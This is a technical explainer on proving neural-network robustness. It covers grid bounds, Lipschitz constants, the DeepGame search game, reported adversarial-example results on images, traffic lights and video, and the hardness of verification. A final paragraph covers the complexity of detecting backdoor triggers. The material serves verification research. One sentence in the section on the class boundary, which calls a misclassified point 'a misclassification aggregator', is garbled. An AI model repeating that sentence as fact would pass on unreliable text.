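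grid answer − d(k,τ)/2 ≤ true radius ≤ grid answer

The Lipschitz constant K lets us check the assumption. Within the covering radius of a grid point, the lead of its label's score over the others can shrink by at most K · d(k,τ)/2, so Theorem 1 requires the lead at every grid point to be at least this large. Wu and colleagues obtain K by adding the Lipschitz constants of two classes' scores, since one score may fall while the other rises.

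For the example network at radius 0.25, a spacing of 0.1 gives 25 grid points, with offsets from −0.2 to 0.2 in each coordinate. The smallest margin on the grid is 0.2, at the five points where a, the change to x1, is 0.2. Every input in the region is within 0.05 of a grid point, so its margin can be at most 0.1 lower than at that point. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 throughout the region, which proves robustness, and this bound equals the true minimum.

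The paper's proof also relies on a lemma that the neighbourhoods of the grid points cover the whole region, but they can fall short of its edge. At radius 0.35 and spacing 0.2, the neighbourhoods extend only to 0.3 and leave out the adversarial example at offset (0.32, 0) that DLV's search missed. Theorem 1 still holds, because it guarantees only a radius of about 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25. But finding no adversarial example on the grid proves the whole region robust only if the neighbourhoods reach its edge.

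### When the class boundary crosses the region

At radius 0.4 and spacing 0.2, the region contains inputs of both classes. The margins at the 25 grid points are:

| | a = −0.4 | a = −0.2 | a = 0 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = ±0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| b = ±0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| b = 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The nearest adversarial examples on the grid are at distance 0.4, and the true radius is 0.3. The error of 0.1 equals the covering radius, so the bound in Theorem 1 holds here. But the theorem does not guarantee it, because its condition requires a margin of at least 0.2 at every grid point, and the margin at offset (0.2, 0.4) is 0.

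The condition is stricter than the proof requires. A misclassified point is a misclassification aggregator, so only points with the original label need a large margin. The point at (0.2, 0.4) has label B, and every point with label A has a margin of at least 0.2, so the error bound follows for this grid. It does not follow for a grid with a spacing of 0.16, where the point at (0.16, 0.32) has label A and a margin of 0.12, less than the required 0.16.

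A finer grid lowers the required margin, but it also places points closer to the boundary, where margins are smaller. If the grid contains an adversarial example, then two neighbouring grid points have different labels, one of them the original label. These points are τ apart, so the margin at the point with the original label is at most Kτ. The condition requires a margin of √n · Kτ/2 in L2 and nKτ/2 in L1, so it cannot hold with more than four inputs in L2 or more than two in L1, however fine the grid. In L∞ the required margin is Kτ/2, so the condition can hold unless K is more than twice the actual rate of change near the boundary.

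In practice, the theorem mainly proves robustness in a region where every grid point has the original label. It gives no general way to measure the distance to a boundary that the grid has crossed. An adversarial example on the grid still gives an upper bound on the radius, but the lower bound has to come from a smaller region where the condition holds.

The number of grid points is the other obstacle. If the scores are probabilities, the margin is at most 1. For an image with 784 pixels and K = 10 in L2, even a margin of 1 at every point would require a spacing of about 0.007, which is less than two grey levels. Such a grid is almost as fine as the set of all digital images, so Wu and colleagues use a game to explore it selectively.

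### Where Lipschitz constants come from

Wu and colleagues assume that a Lipschitz constant is available and leave computing it to other tools. The theorem holds for any upper bound on the true constant, but a looser bound requires a finer grid.

The exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the largest gradient norm on any of its linear pieces. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing it is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. Each ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, and finding the combination of slopes with the largest gradient is as hard as maximizing a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which is NP-hard. Approximating the constant is also hard in general, according to the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain satisfiability problems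 need exponential time.

The easiest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. In L2, the constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, which a program can estimate by repeatedly applying the matrix and its transpose. ReLU and max-pooling layers have a constant of 1. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) also derive bounds for sigmoid, tanh and softmax layers.

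Each layer of the example network has an L∞ constant of 2, so the product is 4, twice the network's true constant. With K = 4, checking the original input alone certifies radii only up to 0.15, the same limit as interval arithmetic and for the same reason. Adding grid points raises the limit slowly, to 0.225 with nine points, 0.25 with 25 and 0.275 with 121.

In deeper networks, the product can be orders of magnitude too large. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, small enough for a grid search to closely approximate the true L2 constant.

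| Layers | Grid search | SeqLip | Product of layer constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.56 | 21.47 | 33.04 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 72.87 | 134.4 |
| 7 | 6.51 | 130.2 | 294.6 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the one the next layer stretches most. SeqLip improves on the product by calculating, for each pair of consecutive layers, how far the ReLUs between them can line up these directions. In an idealised case with unrelated random directions, each set of ReLUs reduces the bound by a factor of about π, so the bound for a network with five linear layers would be about 100 times smaller. The reduction was smaller in practice. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product was 36 million and SeqLip's approximate bound was 5.45 million. With a constant of 36 million, even a gap of 10 between the top two scores would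 certify a distance of less than a millionth.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a tighter approach, LipSDP, which uses the fact that a ReLU's output changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in its input. LipSDP writes this as a quadratic inequality for each neuron and combines the inequalities in a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization problem whose unknowns form a matrix. The bound is generally still above the true constant because the program's constraint is sufficient but not necessary for a valid bound, as *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) explains. One version of LipSDP, which coupled different neurons through a full matrix of multipliers, turned out to have counterexamples. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via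 Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids them by using a diagonal matrix.

### Local constants in 2025

A constant that holds for all inputs can be much too large for a small region. At the input (0.2, 0.5), both neurons of the example network stay inactive for every L∞ change below 0.15. The margin does not change there, so the local constant is 0, although the global constant is 2.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute upper bounds on local L2 constants layer by layer. For each neuron, they bound how fast its weighted sum can change with the input. Multiplying this rate by the region's radius gives a range around the sum's value at the centre. If the ReLU is stable over this range, they fix its slope at 1 or 0, which tightens the bounds for later layers. If all the slopes in a layer are fixed, the layer is linear and the method merges it with the next.

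The method solves a small semidefinite program for each layer instead of one large program, so its computation time grows linearly with depth. A faster but less accurate version replaces these programs with a formula. In the experiments, the bound came close to the gradient norm at the centre when the region was small enough. For use with the grid theorem, the local constant must hold over a region that includes the neighbourhoods of all the grid points. Otherwise, it does not cover some of the inputs between them.

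Mixed-integer programming can also compute exact Lipschitz constants for ReLU networks, as in work by Jordan and Dimakis that Xu and Sivaranjani cite. However, this requires searching over neuron states, which the grid was meant to avoid.

### DeepGO: choosing the points during the search

A fixed grid has the same spacing everywhere, even where the margin is so large that a few points would be enough. Ruan and colleagues' tool, DeepGO, chooses each point according to the results so far. For one input dimension, it evaluates the function at both ends of an interval and draws a line falling from each value at slope K. The function cannot be below these lines, so the point where they meet gives a lower bound on the minimum. DeepGO evaluates the function there, draws new lines from that value and moves to the lowest point of the resulting sawtooth. The smallest value found so far is an upper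 bound, and the search stops when the two bounds are close enough.

In the example network with x2 fixed at 0.5, the margin is 0.6 at x1 = 0.25 and 0.1 at x1 = 0.75. With K = 2, the lower-bound lines from these two points meet at x1 = 0.625 and a height of −0.15. The margin there is 0.35, and the new lines that include this point go no lower than 0.1. This equals the smallest margin found, so three evaluations determine the minimum on this segment exactly.

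When the region has several dimensions, DeepGO nests these searches. Each evaluation in the search over x1 requires a complete search over x2, and so on, so each added dimension multiplies the number of evaluations. The number of neurons affects only the time each evaluation takes.

Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Reluplex and SHERLOCK, a tool based on mixed-integer programming, on six networks with two inputs. DeepGO took about five seconds on average. It was 36 times faster than SHERLOCK and nearly 100 times faster than Reluplex on the queries that Reluplex finished. The other tools had the advantage of a more powerful computer, since their times came from an earlier paper, but two inputs are the easiest case for DeepGO.

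In tests on MNIST images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, eight chosen pixels could take any value from black to white. The networks had up to 19 layers. For one image of a 0, the network's confidence fell from 99.95% to 74.36% at worst, so no change to these pixels could alter the label. For an image of a 9, another network's confidence fell to 1.8%, and it classified the altered image as an 8. The "safe" verdicts do not cover changes to the other 188 pixels.

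They also depend on how DeepGO obtains K. To speed up the search, it takes the steepest slope between neighbouring points evaluated so far and multiplies it by a factor above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit, as the points fill the interval. But the search stops after finitely many points. If the estimate is still too low then, the search's lower bound may be wrong.

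Suppose the search used this rule from the start to find the largest margin of the example network with x1 = 0.5 and x2 between 0.25 and 0.75. The margin is 0.35 at both ends, so the estimated slope is 0 and the search would stop at 0.35. The true maximum is 0.6, in the middle. A search that always uses a proven upper bound on the constant avoids this error. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the estimate from observed slopes, so its tool does not need the network's weights.

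## The two-player game and the search for its value

An image has too many grid points to evaluate them all, so Wu and colleagues treat the search for the nearest adversarial example on the grid as a two-player game. They use algorithms developed for games such as chess and Go, which explore the most promising parts of the grid first. Their bounds can be used before the search is complete.

### States, moves and reward

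Each state of the game is a grid input. In each round, Player I chooses a feature. Player II then chooses one dimension within that feature and raises or lowers it by τ, the grid spacing. Play ends when the label changes or the input leaves the region. (The formal definition fixes one wrong label as the target, which makes no difference when there are only two labels.)

The reward is the distance between the original input and the final one. Player II always tries to minimize this distance, while Player I either cooperates or competes by trying to maximize it. If play leaves the region without reaching an adversarial example, the reward is set to d + ε, just above the region's radius d.

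A strategy gives a player's next move after any history of play, and it may involve chance. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) introduced an earlier version of the game and proved that Player I needs only one fixed choice for each state, because using chance or remembering earlier moves gains nothing. The paper also assumed that every play eventually ends. Player II could raise and lower the same dimension forever, but counting such a play as d + ε solves this problem.

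The features must be disjoint and together include every dimension. For images, Wu and colleagues obtain them in two ways. One uses SIFT, a standard image-processing algorithm that finds distinctive points without access to the network. The other groups pixels by how strongly they affect the network's output.

### Cooperating players

When the players cooperate, the value of the game is the distance from the original input to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. They can reach any grid point by changing one dimension at a time, always towards that point. No point on the way is further from the original input than the destination, so any adversarial example they meet first is at least as close.

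In the game on the example network, the two features are x1 and x2, the step is 0.1 and the L∞ region has radius 0.4. Player I chooses x1 three times, and Player II raises it each time. The margin falls from 0.6 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the label changes to B at (0.8, 0.5). The reward is 0.3. Every grid point within 0.2 of the original has a margin of at least 0.2, so the players cannot do better, and the value equals the true maximum safe radius.

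### Competing players and feature robustness

If Player I competes, it can keep the label from changing by choosing x2 every time. With x1 fixed at 0.5, the margin is 0.6 minus the absolute change in x2, which still leaves 0.1 when x2 reaches 0 or 1. Player II therefore never finds an adversarial example, so the value is d + ε.

Wu and colleagues call this value feature robustness. It is meant to show whether there is a feature such that the label would stay the same if only that feature could be changed. In the example, x2 is such a feature. This gives no protection against someone who can also change x1.

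The competitive value depends on how the inputs are grouped into features. If x1 and x2 form a single feature, Player I has no choice, and the competitive value is 0.3, the same as the cooperative value. With more features, the competitive value is never lower than the cooperative value, because Player I can only make it harder for Player II to reach a nearby adversarial example.

The doctoral thesis *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020) illustrates the idea with a photograph divided into four features: sky, trees, a cat and grass. Distance is the number of changed pixels. Changing two pixels is enough to alter the label if they can be anywhere in the image. Within a single feature, it takes three pixels in the sky or the cat, four in the trees and five in the grass. With a limit of four pixels, the label can therefore be altered within any feature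 except the grass. With a limit of seven, it can be altered within any of them.

### Step lengths and final distance

Wu and colleagues also define feature robustness without a game, using a recursion, and the thesis repeats this definition unchanged. The value of an adversarial example is 0. For any other input, Player I picks a feature, and Player II picks the change within it that minimizes the length of the change plus the feature robustness of the resulting input. The recursion adds up the lengths of all the changes, whereas the game's reward is the direct distance from the first input to the last.

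These quantities can differ even for a single play. In the example network, each of the following plays ends at an adversarial example:

| Moves, each of size 0.1 | Final L∞ distance | Final L2 distance | Final L1 distance | Sum of step lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 up three times | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| x2 up three times, then x1 up three times | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x2 up and down again, then x1 up three times | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

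The sum equals the final distance in L1 if no step is undone, but not in general.

The recursion and the game also allow different moves. In the recursion, Player II can change every dimension of the chosen feature at once, by any number of steps, so it can reach the nearest adversarial example within that feature in one move. Making only part of the change never helps, because Player I can choose the same feature again and two partial changes are never shorter in total than the direct one. The recursion therefore finds the nearest adversarial example within each feature separately and returns the largest of these distances, which is the quantity in the photograph example.

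In the game, Player II moves one step at a time and Player I can switch features between steps, so the result can differ from the recursion's. For example, a classifier might assign label B as soon as either input has risen by 0.3, while the search covers an L1 region of radius 0.35 in steps of 0.1. Each feature on its own has an adversarial example at distance 0.3, so the recursion gives 0.3. In the game, Player I can choose x2 once and x1 from then on, so Player II has to change x2 by 0.1 and can never undo it. By the time x1 has risen by 0.3, the total distance is 0.4, which is outside the region.

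The game would thus suggest that at least one feature is safe, although neither is. Wu and colleagues' claim that the game computes the recursive definition does not hold in general when the players compete. It would hold if Player I had to commit to one feature for the whole game, which amounts to solving a separate cooperative game for each feature. The result for cooperating players is unaffected.

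### An upper bound from Monte Carlo tree search

The game tree has a branch for every possible move and grows too fast to explore in full, so Wu and colleagues bound the value from both sides. They compute the upper bound with Monte Carlo tree search. Each iteration starts at the original input and follows moves through the tree built so far, favouring those that have led to good results but also trying some it has rarely explored. When it reaches a leaf, it adds the possible next states and plays random moves from each until the game ends. It then uses the rewards to update the statistics of every state on the path.

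In the cooperative game, any adversarial example the search finds gives an upper bound on the minimum distance, but a search that finds none proves nothing until it has covered the whole tree. Wicker and colleagues suggest stopping when the best distance has not improved for a set number of iterations, say 20. This is a practical rule, and meeting it does not show that the search has found the minimum.

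In the competitive game, one adversarial example is not enough to give an upper bound on feature robustness. In the example network, the search will soon find (0.8, 0.5) at distance 0.3, but Player I can avoid it by choosing x2. An upper bound requires Player II to have a reply to every choice Player I could make that leads to an adversarial example within that bound.

### A lower bound for cooperating players

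For the cooperative game, the lower bound comes from A*, an algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored. For each state, it adds the distance from the start to an estimate of the distance still to go, then explores the state with the smallest total. An estimate that never exceeds the true remaining distance is called admissible.

Wu and colleagues use the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant K. The label cannot change within this distance, so the estimate is admissible.

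In the example network, K is 2. The totals after one move are:

| First move | Distance so far | Margin | Estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 up | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| x2 up or down | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| x1 down | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.40 |

A* therefore raises x1 first. The smallest total is already 0.3, the exact value of the game, although the search has not yet reached an adversarial example.

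The smallest total is a valid lower bound in L1, because the step lengths on a direct route add up to the final distance. In L∞ and L2 it can be too high, even if the estimate of the remaining distance is admissible. If the margin were 0.6 − a − b, where a and b are the changes to x1 and x2, the nearest adversarial example in L∞ would be at (0.8, 0.8), a distance of 0.3, but the smallest total after one step would be 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. The estimate of the remaining distance, 0.25, is correct, but adding it to the distance so far assumes that later steps always increase the distance. In L∞, raising x2 after x1 doesn't increase the distance until x2 has changed more than x1.

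### A lower bound for competing players

Alpha-beta pruning, long used in chess programs, computes the lower bound for the competitive game. It considers the features Player I could choose and Player II's replies to each, and skips moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose the search has found that one feature guarantees Player I a distance of at least 0.4. If Player II can answer another feature with an adversarial example at distance 0.3, Player I will not choose that feature, so the search can skip Player II's other replies to it.

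Player I needs only one good feature, so a lower bound for any one choice is also a lower bound for the whole game. Any lower bound from the cooperative game also applies, because the competitive value is at least as large.

### What an unfinished search provides

A user who stops the search early has an interval that contains the grid value, provided both bounds are valid. The upper bound comes with an adversarial example, so the network is not robust at that radius or any larger one. Robustness at radii between the two bounds is unknown, and the user cannot tell from the interval which bound is closer to the true value.

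The grid contains no adversarial examples at distances below the lower bound. To extend this to all inputs, the user has to check the conditions of the grid theorem and subtract the covering radius from the lower bound.

### The DeepGame experiments

Wu and colleagues implemented the game in a tool called DeepGame. They tested it on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs to measure how fast the bounds converge and to compare the tool with attacks.

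For one MNIST image in the cooperative game, the upper bound was 2.84 and the lower bound 0.012, a factor of more than 200. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so changing a single pixel by four of its 255 grey levels already exceeds the lower bound. The correction for inputs between grid points is a further problem. With 784 pixels it is 14τ in L2 and far more in L1, so a grid bound of 0.012 says something about all images only if τ is below 0.0009, less than a quarter of a grey level. (The distance cannot be L∞, which never exceeds 1 on this scale.)

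One of the test images for the competitive game was a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship. Monte Carlo tree search gave the upper bound, and alpha-beta pruning gave the lower bound. Because Player I can switch features during the game, these bounds do not necessarily apply to any single feature of the ship.

The bounds also converged more slowly as Wu and colleagues let the players use more features of an image. Limiting the game to a few features makes it easier to solve, but the lower bound then covers only changes to those features, just as DLV's results cover only changes to the dimensions it selects.

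### Runs without a guarantee

DeepGame's best results were as an attack. Wu and colleagues compared it with five other tools on the L0 distance, which counts how many pixels or dimensions changed, regardless of by how much. The others were the Carlini–Wagner attack, JSMA, DLV, Wicker and colleagues' SafeCV, and a tool from the same group, later called DeepTRE, that searches small sets of pixels.

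Wu reports results for the same six tools on 1,000 test images. On MNIST, DeepGame, DeepTRE and the Carlini–Wagner attack needed similar numbers of changes and did better than the other three. On CIFAR-10, DeepTRE needed the fewest, an average of 2.62 pixels. On MNIST, DeepGame took about 23 times as long as DeepTRE, and the Carlini–Wagner attack took about 100 times as long as DeepTRE.

This comparison provides no lower bounds. According to the settings in Wu and colleagues' appendix, DeepGame used A* to find an upper bound, with τ = 1, the full range of a pixel, and an estimate that was not admissible, meaning it could be too high. Such an estimate can lead A* to an adversarial example sooner, but the totals are then no longer lower bounds on the distance to the nearest one. The grid theorem doesn't apply to L0 either. A change to one pixel always has an L0 distance of 1, however large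 the change is, so a Lipschitz constant for L1, L2 or L∞ does not apply to L0.

The traffic-light experiment also produced only adversarial examples. The network had won a public competition run by the company Nexar, with an accuracy above 90% on dashboard-camera images. Wicker and colleagues first reported the results. Using Monte Carlo tree search, they changed the network's answer on 1,000 images by altering an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 input dimensions, in about 0.3 seconds per image. They then made the network classify as green all of the roughly 500 images that it had not originally classified that way, with an average of 3.23 changes. In one case, changing a single pixel of a red light made the network classify it as green with 90% confidence.

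The averages are only upper bounds on the smallest number of changes needed, so the network may be even more fragile than they suggest.

### The earlier game

Wicker and colleagues' version differs mainly in its second player. Player I always tries to minimize the distance to an adversarial example, which maximizes the reward, defined as the inverse of that distance. Player II may help, compete or choose pixels at random, with a higher probability for pixels near the distinctive points that SIFT finds. Wu and colleagues dropped the random player and let Player I compete instead of Player II, which allowed them to ask about the robustness of features.

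The earlier tool, SafeCV, used only Monte Carlo tree search. Wicker and colleagues gave conditions under which finding no adversarial example would prove safety, but the proof requires a complete search of the game tree. In practice, they used the tool for testing. Given one minute per image, SafeCV changed an average of 14.1 dimensions on MNIST, compared with 8.5 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 17 to 20 for two versions of JSMA. The figures for the other attacks came from an earlier paper. Unlike those attacks, SafeCV did not need access to the network's weights.

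The lower bounds were the main advance in DeepGame, but they require a Lipschitz constant. A user who cannot inspect the network can still run the Monte Carlo search to get an upper bound, but has no proven constant from which to compute a lower bound.

### From images to video

In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) extended the cooperative game to networks that classify short videos. Their network combined VGG16, which processes each frame, with a recurrent network that processes the sequence. The features are optical flows, which record how each point in the image appears to move from one frame to the next. Player I chooses a flow and Player II changes values within it.

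They replaced Monte Carlo tree search with a gradient-based method. For a video of a hammer throw, the upper bound was 5,670.31 in L2 distance after 20 iterations. The corresponding change made the network classify the video as front crawl with 99.86% confidence. After 1,000 iterations of A*, the lower bound was 52.95, about a hundredth of the upper bound.

The A* search was slow partly because its estimate was the same for every state. Adding a constant to every total doesn't change their order, so the search works outwards from the original video. However, a constant estimate avoids the problem with margin-based estimates in L2. The algorithm returns the distance of the state it has reached, without the constant, and no adversarial example on the grid can be closer than that.

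Wu and Kwiatkowska write that the guarantee covers every input within the lower bound, including those between grid points. Their error theorem does not support this, because it allows the true radius to be smaller than the grid value by half a cell. The choice of τ is also not fully justified, because their Lipschitz condition limits changes to the video, while the grid consists of changes to the flows. They note that the relation between these changes depends on how the flows are computed, but they leave it unresolved.

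The computation was also slow. Calculating the gradient took around 30 minutes per frame, and updating the lower bound could take hours once the game tree had grown. As with images, using fewer features helped, and the lower bound rose faster when the players could change fewer flows.

Restricting the kind of change also helped. The lower bound reached 548.68 after ten iterations when the only permitted change was to brighten all the pixels of a frame equally. Each such step changes every pixel at once and so covers a large distance, but the result applies only to uniform changes in brightness.

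### Tree search without the game in 2025

Researchers have since published less work of this kind. They still use Monte Carlo tree search for verification, but recent examples apply it to branch and bound, without players, features or a grid of inputs. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents ABONN, a tool that uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide which subproblem to examine next.

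ABONN splits on ReLUs, like the mixed-integer search, but an incomplete verifier bounds each subproblem and proposes a counterexample for ABONN to check. It gives priority to subproblems it has already split many times and to those with the most negative bounds, because these seem most likely to contain a counterexample.

The same tree search can therefore prove robustness as well as disprove it. In DeepGame, a random play that ends without an adversarial example proves nothing about the inputs it did not visit. In ABONN, each positive bound covers every input in a subproblem, so the network is robust once all the subproblems have positive bounds. The order of the search affects only how long it takes. Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 problems and measured speedups of up to 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10 over the other verifiers they tested.

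*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) criticises ABONN for following a fixed policy, which can perform badly when its guesses about counterexamples are wrong. It proposes a randomised search instead, so a second run with a different seed explores the tree in a different order. This method also works on branch-and-bound subproblems, and its only remaining link to the game is that it looks first where an adversarial example seems most likely.

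## Worst-case cost of the four formulations

All four formulations can take exponential time. The underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. But the formulations are exponential in different quantities, and a network that is impractical to verify with one may be easy to verify with another.

### What NP-complete means

Reluplex and the mixed-integer encoding are both used to decide whether some input satisfies one set of linear constraints while its output satisfies another. A yes-or-no problem like this is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof whose length and checking time are bounded by a polynomial in the size of the query. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore yield polynomial-time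 algorithms for all of them.

A "yes" answer to a robustness query means that an adversarial example exists. That example is a short proof that the network is not robust, but nobody knows of short proofs for every "robust" verdict. Proving robustness is coNP-complete.

### From a logical formula to a network

Katz and colleagues proved hardness by translating 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, three small building blocks, or gadgets, turn the formula into a network:

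- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(p, q, r) = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)
- and(y1, …, yn) = y1 + … + yn, which has to equal n

In the clause "x1 or not x2 or x3", if x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, all three parts are 0 and the "or" gadget outputs 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. If x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 0, the parts are 1, 1 and 0, and the output is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. The ReLU keeps the output at 1 when more than one part is true, so the sum over n clauses is n only if every clause is true.

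A network's inputs can also be fractions, which make the translation incorrect. No truth value of x satisfies both "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x". But at x = 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so both "or" gadgets output 1. The translation needs another gadget to exclude fractional inputs.

### Two flaws in the proof

Katz and colleagues' extra gadget computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and the query requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that this allows every x from 0 to 1, not only values within ε of 0 or 1 as Katz and colleagues wrote. With ε = 0.1, for example, x = 0.5 gives 0, which is within the limits. Sälzer and Lange's replacement, ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5, is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues made a slightly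 different repair in a later version of their paper.

The other flaw was in the proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the satisfying input as the short proof, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they did not show that a satisfying input with a short representation always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use one bit per ReLU to record whether it is active. Fixing these states leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), the extended version of their paper, also fills the gap in the original proof, using the fact that if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with a short representation.

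### How simple a hard network can be

One hidden layer and one output are enough for NP-hardness. For the clause above, Sälzer and Lange's construction gives

y = |x1 − 0.5| + |x2 − 0.5| + |x3 − 0.5| − ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3)

where each absolute value takes two ReLUs. For inputs between 0 and 1, y reaches 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1 and the clause is true. It is 0.5 at (0, 1, 0) and 1.5 at (1, 0, 0).

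This is also a local robustness query. The margin is 1.5 − y, and the region is all inputs within L∞ distance 0.5 of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a point where y is 0. The adversarial examples are exactly the assignments that make the clause true. For a formula with more clauses, the network is robust in this region exactly when the formula has no solution, so local robustness is no easier in the worst case than the general query.

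The problem also stays NP-hard if all weights and biases are limited to three values: one negative, zero and one positive. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), the problem is NP-hard even for networks four neurons wide that run repeatedly on their own output.

Limiting the number of inputs helps only if the depth is limited too. A network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n neurons each (ℓ layers in total) has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. An algorithm can list these pieces and solve a linear program on each. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that this simple method is essentially optimal in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If the depth can grow, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input.

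Approximating the largest output within any constant factor is also NP-hard, and the same is true of the Lipschitz constant for networks with two or more hidden layers.

### Splits, grid points and game trees

With k unstable ReLUs, Reluplex or a mixed-integer optimizer may have to split the problem into 2ᵏ cases and solve a linear problem for each. Additional inputs make each linear problem larger but don't directly add cases.

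The number of points in a grid search grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each of 784 pixels can stay the same or change by one level up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ images to check, or about 10³⁷⁴. Adding ReLUs makes each evaluation slower but doesn't increase the number of images.

| Network | Combinations of ReLU states | Grid points, 3 values per input | Grid points, 100 values per input |
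|---|---|---|---|
| Example network | 4 | 9 | 10,000 |
| 5 inputs, 300 unstable ReLUs | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 243 | 10¹⁰ |
| 784 inputs, 121 unstable ReLUs | 3 × 10³⁶ | 10³⁷⁴ | 10¹⁵⁶⁸ |

The second row has the dimensions of a collision-avoidance network, with every ReLU assumed unstable. A grid is practical here, and Jia and Rinard's exhaustive check of such a network took less than a second. The figure for ReLU states is too high because five inputs cannot produce every combination. The 50 neurons of the first hidden layer divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 parts, and each later layer can divide each existing part into at most the same number. Six layers therefore allow at most about 2 × 10³⁸ combinations, which is still far too many to list.

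The third row matches an MNIST network whose inputs no grid could cover, but which MIPVerify checked in a few seconds per image. For networks with thousands of inputs, case splitting is better than a grid if few ReLUs are unstable, but neither has a useful worst-case limit if many are. Grids also suit networks with smooth activation functions.

The time to solve the two-player game also grows with the size of the grid. Wu and colleagues proved that this time is polynomial in d/τ, the radius divided by the step size, but exponential in the number of inputs, which also raises the degree of the polynomial. Halving the step multiplies the number of grid points by about 32 with five inputs and by about 10²³⁶ with 784.

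Searching the game as a tree can be even slower, because the tree contains a separate branch for every order of moves. Twenty changes to different pixels produce the same image in any of their 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. Wu and colleagues estimate the size of the tree at roughly nʰ, where n is the number of input dimensions and h is the length of the longest play. Their estimates are 1000²⁰ (10⁶⁰) for small images such as MNIST digits and 50,000¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁷⁰) for the photographs in the ImageNet competition. The estimate for small images is below 10³⁷⁴ only because it assumes plays of at most 20 moves, while changing all 784 pixels would take 784 moves.

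### Noise, backdoors and uncertain weights

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that adding a little random noise to a network's parameters does not guarantee that exact verification becomes fast on average, assuming that randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Noise might be expected to help because hard networks built from logical formulas have very regular weights, and because the simplex method's rare slow cases do become fast on average after a small random change.

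The proof uses formulas that either have a solution or have at least a tenth of their clauses violated by every assignment. In the corresponding networks, the gap between the largest output and the decision threshold grows in proportion to the number of clauses, m. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias has an effect that also grows with m but usually stays smaller than the gap, so the noise changes the correct verdict with probability at most e^(−m/8). Soltanalian stresses that the result covers worst-case networks and does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

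Some other security questions are harder than robustness. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) considers backdoors, in which an attacker has trained the network to react to a hidden trigger. A trigger exists if some pattern works on all inputs in a set. When the trigger's values come from a finite list, deciding whether such a pattern exists is one level above robustness in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that begins with P and NP. A polynomial number of robustness queries therefore cannot answer this question unless the hierarchy collapses, which most theorists consider unlikely.

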